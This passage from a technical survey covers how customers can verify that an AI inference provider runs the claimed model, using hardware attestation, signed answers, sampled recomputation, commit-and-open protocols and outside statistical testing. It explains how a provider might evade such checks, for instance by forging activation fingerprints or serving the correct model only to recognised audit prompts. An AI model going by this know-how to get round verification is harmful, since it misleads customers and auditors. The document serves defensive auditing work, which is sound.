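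The root then goes into the operating system kernel's start-up instructions, which the boot measurement covers. Whenever the server reads a block of the weights, the kernel hashes it, follows the tree to the root and returns an error if the values don't match. The report signed at start-up therefore covers weights that the machine has not yet loaded. Checking a signature on the files beforehand would be weaker, because whoever controls the host could change the disk after the check.

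These checks make the first load from disk about 80 per cent slower but don't affect the speed of answers, because by then the weights are in the GPU's memory. The customer then relies on the memory's isolation and on the serving program. That program could read the correct weights and then answer without using them, so outsiders need to inspect its source code as well as the root.

The method also works for private weights, but someone the customers trust must then connect the root to a model the customers know. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to attach a benchmark score to the hash of such weights.

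### Releasing keys to approved machines

The owner of a closed model also wants to hide the weights from whoever operates the hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design in which the weights stay encrypted in storage and a keyserver releases the key only to a machine with the right measurements. In the version described with Pattern Labs, the machine opens a secure connection to the keyserver and sends its signed report, which contains a new public key. The keyserver checks the report, then uses that public key to encrypt the weights' decryption key and sends it back, so only that machine can decrypt it.

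Anthropic's design keeps the trusted part small. Most of the serving software changes often, so it stays outside the trusted part. A short program called the loader runs on an isolated virtual machine, decrypts the weights and the requests, and passes them to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. Anthropic presented the design as a sketch and said it was too early to predict what it would offer customers.

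Key release protects the weights by ensuring that only approved machines can run the model, but it provides little evidence of where an answer came from. A provider could still send some requests to a cheaper model whose weights need no key. To rule this out, the customer needs both a report that covers the weights and an encrypted connection to the machine that issued the report.

### What the report certifies

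A full certificate would state that y = F(W, c, x, r). An attestation report certifies that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular hash and, in a system like Tinfoil's, that this software can read only the committed weights. The report contains neither the input x nor the answer y, so the customer infers that the equation holds by assuming that the program does what its source code suggests, that nobody altered it after it loaded, and that the answer came from this machine.

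If the measured program fixes the sampling rule, the stopping rule and the reasoning budget, the report covers all three with no extra work, whereas a proof system needs equations for each. The same reasoning applies to other programs. For example, a system called AFTUNE uses trusted hardware to check fine-tuning. But if the program fetches its system prompt from an ordinary database after starting, the provider can change the prompt without changing the report.

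*AEX* (2026), a proposal for tracing responses from AI services, makes a similar distinction. Attestation identifies the code or environment that is running, but it is only indirectly connected to a given response unless the application adds a direct link.

An encrypted connection to the attested machine may satisfy the customer, but it doesn't let them prove to anyone else that a reply came from that machine. Both sides of an ordinary encrypted connection hold the same keys, so the customer could have written the reply themselves. The software company that announced a security review in March would still have no proof to show its own customers in November. The encrypted connection may also end before it reaches the protected machine. NanoGPT, a service that offers attested models, warns in its *TEE Verification* that readable text may still exist at gateways outside the machine, where someone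 could change it.

### Signing each answer

The measured program can close much of this gap by signing every answer. Phala's *Confidential AI API* describes a service that creates a signing key pair inside the protected environment when it starts. The attestation contains the public key, and the service signs each result with the private key. Anyone can then check that the result came from a holder of the private key, and that the key pair belongs to the attested machine.

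Duddu and He include more in the signature, which covers the system prompt, the input, the hash of the model, the output and a nonce. This is close to a per-answer certificate, but it still requires trust in the hardware and the program. The system prompt can stay secret if only a commitment to it is published, as in Song's scheme.

Signing an answer takes very little time. In one of Duddu and He's applications, requesting a new hardware report for each answer increased the running time by 0.07 to 0.13 per cent. Attesting a key once and signing later answers with it increased the running time by 0.003 to 0.005 per cent. These percentages are especially small because the baseline includes the time taken by extra models that check each answer for leaks. In another application, the work took about half a millisecond per participant, which would be negligible for an answer that takes two seconds.

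Signatures help only if someone checks them. Phala now issues a receipt with hashes of the exact request and response, but according to its documentation, ordinary client programs verify none of this. A full check has to cover the gateway's report, the encrypted connection, the receipt's signature and both hashes, as well as separate evidence about the machine that ran the model behind the gateway. The quality of that evidence varies by provider. The customer also needs to keep an independent list of approved software releases, because without one, a valid receipt shows only that some program ran on genuine hardware.

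A receipt is also less durable than a proof. Someone who extracted a chip's key in October could sign a receipt dated March, and a customer couldn't tell it from a genuine one. Publishing a hash of each receipt when the service issues it would make backdating much harder.

### How much speed it costs

Confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside these environments, slows a GPU mainly by encrypting its communication, while calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 per cent on NVIDIA's H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200.

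Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym. On one H100, the output of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, or 15 per cent. A 30-billion-parameter model lost 17 per cent. The paper reports these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the slower speed. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token, and the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues advise operators to plan for 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity.

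*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation. Asad and Grunseid timed a single instruction sent from the processor to a B200 GPU and found that encryption increased the time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A common serving program sent about 185 such instructions to generate one token for each request in a batch. Encryption therefore added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay.

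With another standard program, the loss reached 34 to 39 per cent because encryption forced the GPU to wait between steps. After software fixes, a single GPU lost less than 1 per cent on most workloads. A large model lost about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight, because the GPUs also encrypt the data they exchange. The loss was larger for short replies, at about 14 per cent for 256 tokens.

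Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in a low figure, but they compared both modes on the same machine and explained where the time went. Their results suggest that software configuration accounts for much of the difference between studies. They did not test whether the protection works.

### Services that offer it now

Tinfoil, Phala and NEAR AI already sell attested answers from open models. NEAR AI lets developers request the signed Intel and NVIDIA reports for a named model. A company press release on Business Wire in December 2025 listed the browser maker Brave among the services using NEAR AI's system, and NEAR AI has since added the AI service Venice AI to its list of users.

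Larger companies use the same technology mainly for privacy. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own TPU chips and gives a machine working credentials only if the machine's attestation matches internal reference values. This check protects users' data, but it doesn't by itself let a customer verify the model, because the reference values are internal. Sun and Guzzo (2026) presented a TikTok system designed to let users verify its privacy protection themselves.

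### When the provider owns the machine

Confidential computing usually protects a tenant's data from the company that runs the data center. With a certificate, the provider is the one under suspicion, and it may own the hardware and have years of private access to it. That access matters because, as noze notes, NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its guarantee.

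Since 2025, academic researchers have published attacks on current server processors that let a machine without proper protection produce a valid report. Intel and AMD replied that these products don't promise to resist physical attacks. That is a reasonable answer to a tenant who trusts the data centre's guards, but a poor one to a customer who suspects its owner.

The objection is weaker when the provider rents its machines, because cheating this way would require the cloud company's help. Anthropic's design relies on its compute providers for physical security. When a provider owns its data centres, attestation deters casual substitution and catches mistakes, but it would not stop a determined owner with enough skill. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reaches a similar conclusion about governments, rating none of twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI in use as adequate against a highly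 capable state that runs the model itself.

### Keys, firmware and missing support

Even without a physical attack, the customer depends on the chipmaker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that the signing key must not leak and that the hardware must measure software correctly. If either condition fails, a false report can pass every check described so far.

Outsiders can examine only part of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's technology, notes that the company has opened some components but most remain closed. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA. The developer on NVIDIA's forum was still asking what the driver's published measurements cover. NVIDIA publishes reference values that let a verifier recognise an approved release, but not judge whether it is safe. Intel's verification service is independent of the AI provider,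 but it does not provide an independent check on Intel.

Many chips also lack the features needed for attestation. NVIDIA introduced them for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and *Attestable Audit* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as suitable. For other accelerators, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching an ordinary chip to a protected processor. Data then travels between the two unencrypted, and both companies acknowledge that this arrangement is not completely secure. Anthropic has asked hardware designers to build the protection into the accelerators themselves.

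## The case for recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor can judge the provider by recomputing a small random sample of its answers on a trusted copy of the model. The provider keeps its ordinary floating-point model and chips.

Recomputing a sample of answers can catch cheating because a provider saves so little on each answer that it has to cheat often. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At $3, a 500-token reply costs 0.15 cents, and a provider that halves this with a cheaper model saves less than a tenth of a cent. It has to cheat about 13 million times to save $10,000, and fraud on that scale will show up in almost any sample. Accidental faults are often just as widespread. *DiFR* cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks,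 and some English prompts received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

Checking an answer also takes less computing than producing it, because the verifier can feed the finished reply through the model in a single pass. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this pass often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the reply. At that rate, rechecking one answer in a hundred adds 0.2 to 0.3 per cent to the computing required. Proving the same share with FlashProve adds at least 72 per cent.

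### How many answers to check

Suppose a provider cheats on a share s of its answers and an auditor picks k of them at random. Each pick is honest with probability 1 − s, so all k are honest with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance that the sample contains at least one false answer is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

If the provider cheats on 5 per cent of answers and the auditor checks 60, the chance of missing the cheating is 0.95^60, or 0.046, so the chance of catching it is about 95 per cent. The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula, so 60 checks work as well for a billion answers as for ten thousand. For the same chance of detection, the auditor needs about 300 checks if the provider cheats on one answer in a hundred, and about 3,000 if it cheats on one in a thousand.

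The formula assumes that every check is correct. If a check catches only half of the false answers, 60 checks catch the provider 78 per cent of the time. False alarms are a more serious problem. If a check wrongly flags one honest answer in a hundred, 60 checks of an honest provider will produce at least one flag 45 per cent of the time. An auditor therefore has to combine evidence from many answers before accusing a provider.

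The provider must also be unable to predict which answers the auditor will check. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that pays for valid batches of answers and penalises invalid ones. Since the provider doesn't know which batches the auditor will check, it has a reason to be honest on all of them. The penalty can make up for a low rate of checking. If cheating saves a tenth of a cent per answer and the auditor checks one answer in 10,000, a fine above $10 for each false answer the auditor finds makes cheating unprofitable.

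Random checks are much less useful to someone who holds one particular answer. Sixty clean checks suggest that the provider cheats on fewer than one answer in twenty, but this person's answer could still be false. If the provider altered one answer in a million to mislead one person, 60 random checks would have a 0.006 per cent chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore very unlikely to catch the targeted interference that Forethought considers. The holder has to get that particular answer checked, which is possible only if somebody kept the necessary records.

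### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

One such record is a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The verifier runs the provider's reply through the trusted copy and compares the resulting activations with the provider's. Storing all the activations would take too much space. Ong and colleagues calculate that the final-layer activations alone would fill 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 exchanges of 4,096 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter model.

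TOPLOC uses only the 128 largest activations from the final layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. Each activation's position and value define a point. To save space, TOPLOC stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points instead of the positions and values themselves.

Suppose there are only two points, a value of 7 at position 1 and a value of 11 at position 3. The line 5 + 2X passes through both, so the provider sends the numbers 5 and 2. The verifier reruns the text and finds its own two largest activations. If they are also at positions 1 and 3, the verifier can compare their values with the 7 and 11 that the line gives there. If the provider had run another model, the verifier's largest activations would probably be elsewhere, for example at positions 2 and 4. The line gives 9 and 13 there, which would match the verifier's values only by accident.

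With 128 points, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. Two more bytes hold a number that maps the positions into a smaller range. The fingerprint for every 32 new tokens therefore takes up 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The comparison allows for rounding. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The verifier counts the exponents that differ and measures the typical difference between the mantissas. It rejects the fingerprint if either result is too large.

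Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on thousands of replies from three models. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision that they tried, with no false alarms, and it also worked when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. In their preprint, they claimed that checking was up to 100 times faster than generation. In the peer-reviewed version, Ong and Ferrante claim only that it is "significantly faster", which fits better with Karvonen and colleagues' figure of three to five times.

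The perfect score applies only to the changes Ong and colleagues tested. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses smaller changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. A detector calibrated for each model could recognise 4-bit weights from the same fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues also designed a fingerprint that compresses the activations with a random matrix. It detects 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and needs 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC.

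Any fingerprint of this kind shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated it. A provider could take text from anywhere, run the right model over it once and send a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would still have to pay for running the right model, which removes the main reason to cheat. That seems only partly right. Processing existing text costs less than generating it, so the provider would still save some money, and a provider that wants to change the content of the reply may not care about the cost.

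If a provider could prepare its fingerprint after learning which answers would be audited, it would need to run the right model only for those answers. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) therefore requires the provider to commit to the fingerprint before any request to open the record. The fingerprint comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. The commitment adds 224 bytes per request. It increases running time by at most 2.1 per cent when the server handles 32 requests together, and by 18.5 per cent when it handles one.

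### Replaying a reply with its seed

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, checks the chosen tokens directly and needs no fingerprint. The provider and verifier share the random seed. Most serving programs use the seed to generate a random number for each token in the vocabulary, add that number to the token's score, and choose the token with the highest total. The verifier gets the same random numbers from the same seed, so any difference in the totals must come from the scores.

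Suppose the scores for "red", "blue" and "green" are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and 0.7, so the verifier expects "blue". If the provider's reply has "blue" at this position, the divergence is 0. If it has "red", the divergence is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, which rounding might explain. If it has "green", the divergence is 1.7, which is much harder to explain. In general, the divergence is

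δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p])

where ℓ is the score, g the random number, T the temperature, v the verifier's token and p the provider's. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

In honest runs, over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. With minor faults, often more than 95 per cent still match, so the verifier needs many tokens to tell a faulty run from an honest one. The table shows the AUC for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The AUC is the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty run scores worse than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

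| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 8-bit storage of the conversation so far | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

A single reply of 300 tokens can therefore reveal the use of 4-bit weights, although a strict auditor would want more tokens. If the auditor accepts at most 1 per cent false alarms, the corresponding figure is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1 at 1,000. Smaller faults show up only over thousands of tokens, so the evidence concerns a batch of replies, not a single reply. The small temperature change is easier to detect when both parties use the same type of GPU and the same software.

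The shared seed also makes evasion harder. Without it, a verifier can only measure how probable the provider's tokens were under the right model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average probability looked right, but the same method did not defeat Token-DiFR.

Few customers can use the full method yet, because it requires the provider to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it samples. At temperature zero no seed is needed, so anyone with an open model's weights can already check its answers. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

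Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-zero check on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each service 2,000 prompts, collected about 500,000 tokens of output and compared the divergence with that of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit copy and SiliconFlow's to those of the 8-bit copy, which matched what each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

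The study shows that the method works on real services, but also that a harmless difference in configuration can easily look like a substituted model. It did not establish that any of the five had cheated.

### Committing to the whole run and opening part of it

A provider can also commit to every intermediate number in a run and later reveal only the parts that the verifier picks at random. This resembles the start of a cryptographic proof, but the provider doesn't have to compute the proof itself. Anchuri and colleagues, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that this method takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

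Suppose a tiny network has the inputs 1 and 2. One middle neuron computes 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the other computes 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. The output neuron computes 1 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 18. If the provider wants to claim 20 and changes only the output, a check of the output neuron fails. It can make that check pass by changing the 7 to an 8, since 1 × 4 + 2 × 8 = 20. But then a check of the second middle neuron fails, because its inputs still give 7. The provider can keep moving the error back through the network until it reaches the request, which the customer already knows.

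The verifier therefore follows a path from the output to the input. It checks an output neuron, randomly picks one of the neurons that feed into it, checks that one, and repeats until it reaches the input. The provider opens its commitments to the necessary weights and activations. Anchuri and colleagues rejected the simpler test of checking one neuron anywhere in the network because differences between models tend to appear in the late layers, so a check of an early layer would often pass even if the model were different.

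In the example, the path reaches the altered neuron half of the time. The protocol's main weakness is that this chance shrinks as the layer grows. In a layer with 4,000 neurons, a path would reach a single altered neuron only one time in 4,000, and by the detection formula, the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the change.

A provider that runs a cheaper model cannot easily confine the difference to one neuron. In tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the activations of different models differed enough for the path test to tell the models apart every time. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records by three methods, including one that adjusted the activations step by step to fit the true weights. None of the forgeries passed on any of the millions of paths tested. These results are encouraging, but a better attack may exist, and security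 against arbitrary cheating with language models remains an open problem.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) distinguishes between sampling requests and sampling parts of a single request. A system can do both, but the probabilities multiply. If an auditor opens 1 per cent of requests and 10 per cent of each one, the auditor has a one in a thousand chance of finding a fault in just one part of one request.

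*CommitLLM*, which the company LambdaClass developed with the research centre CCSD, applies commit-and-open to language models with published weights. CCSD (2026) announced it in April. The provider returns a short receipt with each answer and opens the record only on request. The verifier checks the matrix products with Freivalds' test, which uses random vectors. Because the verifier keeps these vectors secret, it can do most of the computation in advance.

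Suppose a weight matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the secret vector is (2, 3). Before any request arrives, the verifier multiplies the vector by the matrix and gets (11, 16). The provider later claims that the matrix turns the input (5, 7) into (19, 43). The verifier computes 2 × 19 + 3 × 43 = 167 and 11 × 5 + 16 × 7 = 167, so the claim passes. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, this check takes about 10,000 multiplications, compared with 26 million to recompute the output. The provider must never learn the vector, but other people can choose their own vectors because the weights are public.

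An ordinary processor can therefore do the checking. CCSD reports 1.3 milliseconds per token for a routine check of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Recording the run slows the provider's generation by 12 to 14 per cent, and preparing the commitment takes more time, which LambdaClass measures separately. This overhead is much larger than that of sharing a seed and about as large as some of the measured losses from trusted hardware.

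CommitLLM checks matrix products precisely but attention only approximately, because GPUs don't reproduce attention exactly. A routine check samples the stored record of the earlier conversation, while a deep audit opens all of it. LambdaClass describes the system as a prototype and has so far measured the corrected attention check on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Settling a dispute between two providers

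When two providers give different answers to the same request, a referee can find out which one is wrong by recomputing a single step of the run. Each provider commits to its numbers after every step. Suppose the run has eight steps, and the providers agree on the input but not on the final result. The referee first compares their numbers after step 4, which match, then after step 6, which differ, and then after step 5, which match. The dispute is therefore about step 6, and the referee recomputes that step from the numbers both providers accept.

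Each question halves the range, so a run of a trillion steps would take only about 40 questions. The blockchain systems Arbitrum and Optimism already use this method for other computations, and Anchuri and colleagues adapt it to AI models.

The method needs at least one honest provider. If both give the same false answer, there is no dispute to settle. If they give different false answers, the referee can show that one is wrong, but the other is false too. VeriLLM, a protocol by Qu and Yang (2025) that combines reruns with commitments, similarly assumes that at least one verifier is honest. Its checks take about 1 per cent as much computation as the original inference.

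Two honest providers must also get identical numbers at every step, or the referee will blame one of them for a rounding difference. Special serving software can ensure this when both run the same program on the same type of chip.

### Who holds the weights

These methods help customers of open models much more than customers of closed ones. A verifier needs a full copy of the weights to use TOPLOC or DiFR, and CommitLLM's verifier needs them once, to prepare its secret vectors. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot use their methods on a closed model, although the provider can use them to check its own servers. This limitation is serious because customers who distrust a provider can run an open model elsewhere, but a closed model may be available from only one company.

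Supporters can reply that the provider could give a copy of the weights to an auditor, such as an accounting firm or a government institute, which would recheck a sample of answers and publish the results. Customers would have to trust the auditor to report honestly, and the provider would have to trust it to keep the weights secure. This is reasonable where a regulator can require it, but a provider has little reason to volunteer, since somebody could steal the extra copy.

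The auditor also needs answers to check. It could pose as an ordinary customer and send its own prompts, but a provider that recognised those prompts could run the right model only for them. The auditor could prevent this by choosing at random from all the answers the provider has already committed to, but it would then see customers' private conversations.

*IMMACULATE* lets the auditor check answers without the weights, because the auditor asks the provider for a cryptographic proof instead of rerunning the model. The provider sends a commitment to the scores behind the model's choices with each reply, which requires it to store about 1 KB per token. The auditor poses as a customer and reveals its identity only after the reply arrives.

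Other attempts solve only part of the problem. In Anchuri and colleagues' path test, the verifier needs only a commitment to the weights, but every check reveals some of them. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) have the verifier check only the layers that matter most for the output, so it doesn't need to rerun the model or use a GPU. They report that this adds 0.97 per cent to the provider's time and takes the verifier 0.12 per cent of the inference time. But their design assumes a published model, and the chance of detecting a fault depends on which layers the verifier checks.

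*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes a method in which the customer needs neither the weights nor a GPU. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt, and the provider runs the model without being able to read the prompt. The provider returns the model's scores for every position, and the customer compares those for the extra tokens, which don't affect the rest of the prompt, with a list that a trusted party prepared in advance. Three extra tokens can be placed in a 100-token prompt in about 177,000 ways, so a provider has little chance of guessing which positions it must compute correctly.

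In tests, rounding changed the scores for the extra tokens by a total of at most 11, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471, which leaves a wide margin between an honest run and a slightly modified model. But running a model on encrypted data is far slower than running it normally. The trusted party also needs the weights to prepare the list, and would have to prepare a new one each time the provider updated the model.

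## The case for testing a service from outside

Outside testing needs only an ordinary customer account, whereas proofs and attestation need the provider's cooperation and recomputation needs a copy of the weights. The customer sends prompts to the service, keeps the replies and compares them with replies from a trusted source or with earlier replies from the same service.

The main argument for testing a service from outside is that customers can do it today, without anyone's permission. Few providers issue certificates, and one that wants to hide a change has no reason to start. Outside tests work even on closed models, because the service's own earlier replies can serve as the reference. They can also detect anything that alters the text, including a new system prompt, a different temperature or a bug in the serving software, whereas a certificate covers only what its designers included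 in the statement.

The tests are also cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the price of one audit at 0.3 to 4.8 cents for the four models they costed.

### Telling a change from chance

A model usually draws its words at random, so two batches of replies differ even when nothing has changed. The auditor has to use what statisticians call a two-sample test to decide whether the two batches differ by more than chance would explain.

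Suppose an auditor uses one prompt that the model can answer only with "yes" or "no". In March the model answers "yes" half of the time. By November the provider has changed the model, and it answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time. The auditor doesn't know either rate and can only count answers. They collect the same number of answers in each month and report a change if the two counts of "yes" are far enough apart.

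| Answers per month | Gap between the counts that raises the alarm | False alarms if nothing changed | Chance of missing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 6% | 82% |
| 200 | 20 | 5% | 48% |
| 200 | 30 | 0.3% | 83% |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 2% |
| 800 | 60 | 0.3% | 15% |

With 200 answers, a stricter rule almost eliminates false alarms but misses most real changes. Reducing both errors requires more answers, and detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many.

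False alarms also add up over repeated tests. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an hourly test would raise more than one a day on average, even if the service never changed.

### Comparing whole replies

Real replies are long enough that two are rarely identical, so the auditor needs to measure how similar they are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three positions out of four.

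If the model is unchanged, a March reply should resemble a November reply as much as it does another March reply. Suppose two replies from the same month match at 12 positions on average, but a March reply and a November reply match at only 9. The test adds the averages for the two months and subtracts twice the average across them, which gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether 6 is unusual, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random piles, recalculate the figure, and repeat this a thousand times. If only three shuffles reach 6, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the months.

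Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten replies to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across compressed and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning a model for one purpose evidently changes its replies on other subjects too, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what the provider changed.

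In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from the same test. With smaller models, it detected compression less than 20 per cent of the time. They estimated chance variation by shuffling, which Gao and colleagues warn can somewhat reduce the test's power, but this may not explain the whole difference in results. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. A compressed model seems much harder to detect from text alone than a different model.

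Much simpler measurements can work if the auditor has enough text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare features such as word count and emotional tone. For word count, the test finds the length at which the share of replies up to that length differs most between the two batches. If 40 per cent of the March replies and 55 per cent of the November replies have at most 100 words, the gap at that length is 15 percentage points.

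Word count did better than most of the sophisticated features. Dima and colleagues also tested tone by adding a sentence to a Llama model's system prompt, telling it to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Its book reviews looked normal to a reader, but the average sentiment score across 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42.

Miao and colleagues ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours instead of writing a long reply, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts and compares them with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source. In tests on 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, nearly all of the 240 possible substitutions were clearly distinguishable from honest service. For four models they examined more closely, the audit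 reached the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time.

### Reading the probabilities

Some services return the text along with the probabilities behind each token, usually as logarithms. These log probabilities contain far more information than the token alone. In the yes-or-no example, the auditor needed about 800 answers a month to detect the change reliably. With log probabilities, one answer each month would show the value for "yes" rising from −0.69 in March (a probability of 50 per cent) to −0.51 in November (60 per cent).

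Log probabilities still vary a little between identical requests because of floating-point nondeterminism, so the auditor has to average several. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token. They average each possible token's log probability over a batch of requests, measure how much the averages have changed since the previous batch, and use a permutation test to judge whether the change could be due to chance.

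Testing a service from outside can detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters are harder to detect because they change the model much less. In one small model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of adapter training.

The method depends on what the provider chooses to reveal. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is an address at which one provider offers one model.)

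### Prompts on which the model is undecided

An auditor who sees only text can get similar sensitivity by choosing the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that searches for "border inputs", which are prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score.

If only two tokens are possible and the first leads the second by a score of d, the model picks the first with probability

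p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose the two are tied, so each has a probability of 50 per cent, and a small update then gives the first token a lead of 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises to only 51.2 per cent, and the auditor would need about 50,000 answers before and after the update to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3 per cent, so a few answers are enough.

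Low temperature helps only if the scores are tied. If the first token already led by 0.2, the model would pick it practically every time at a temperature of 0.01, both before and after the update. The general rule for two tokens is that the evidence in one answer about a small shift s in the lead is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (s/T)²

As the temperature T falls, 1/T² grows without limit. If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 0.25, so the evidence grows too. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, and the evidence falls toward zero. At a temperature of 1, the multiplier on s² is about 0.25 whether the tokens are tied or 0.2 apart. At 0.01, it is 2,500 for tied tokens and about 0.00002 for tokens 0.2 apart.

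Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding makes them fairly common. Floating-point nondeterminism can then break a tie either way, even at a temperature of zero. This nondeterminism makes recomputation difficult, but it helps the auditor here.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later checks the service with only three answers to each. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged service will all be the same a quarter of the time, so using one prompt would give too many false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about one in a thousand.

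The table shows the cost of testing a service every hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The AUC measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones. The two studies used different sets of open models and modifications, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Models in the study | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
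| 100 algebra questions | Text | 5 | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing, original settings | Text | 5 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Model equality testing, temperature zero | Text | 9 | $67 | 0.88 |
| B3IT | Text | 9 | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 5 | $0.14 | 0.92 |

B3IT therefore does slightly better than the best competing text-only method at about a thirtieth of the cost. When that method was limited to B3IT's budget, its AUC fell to 0.61.

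### What audits of live services found

Researchers have used three of these methods on commercial endpoints.

| Audit | Endpoints | Period | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, from nine providers | Summer 2024 | Meta's published weights | 11 differed |
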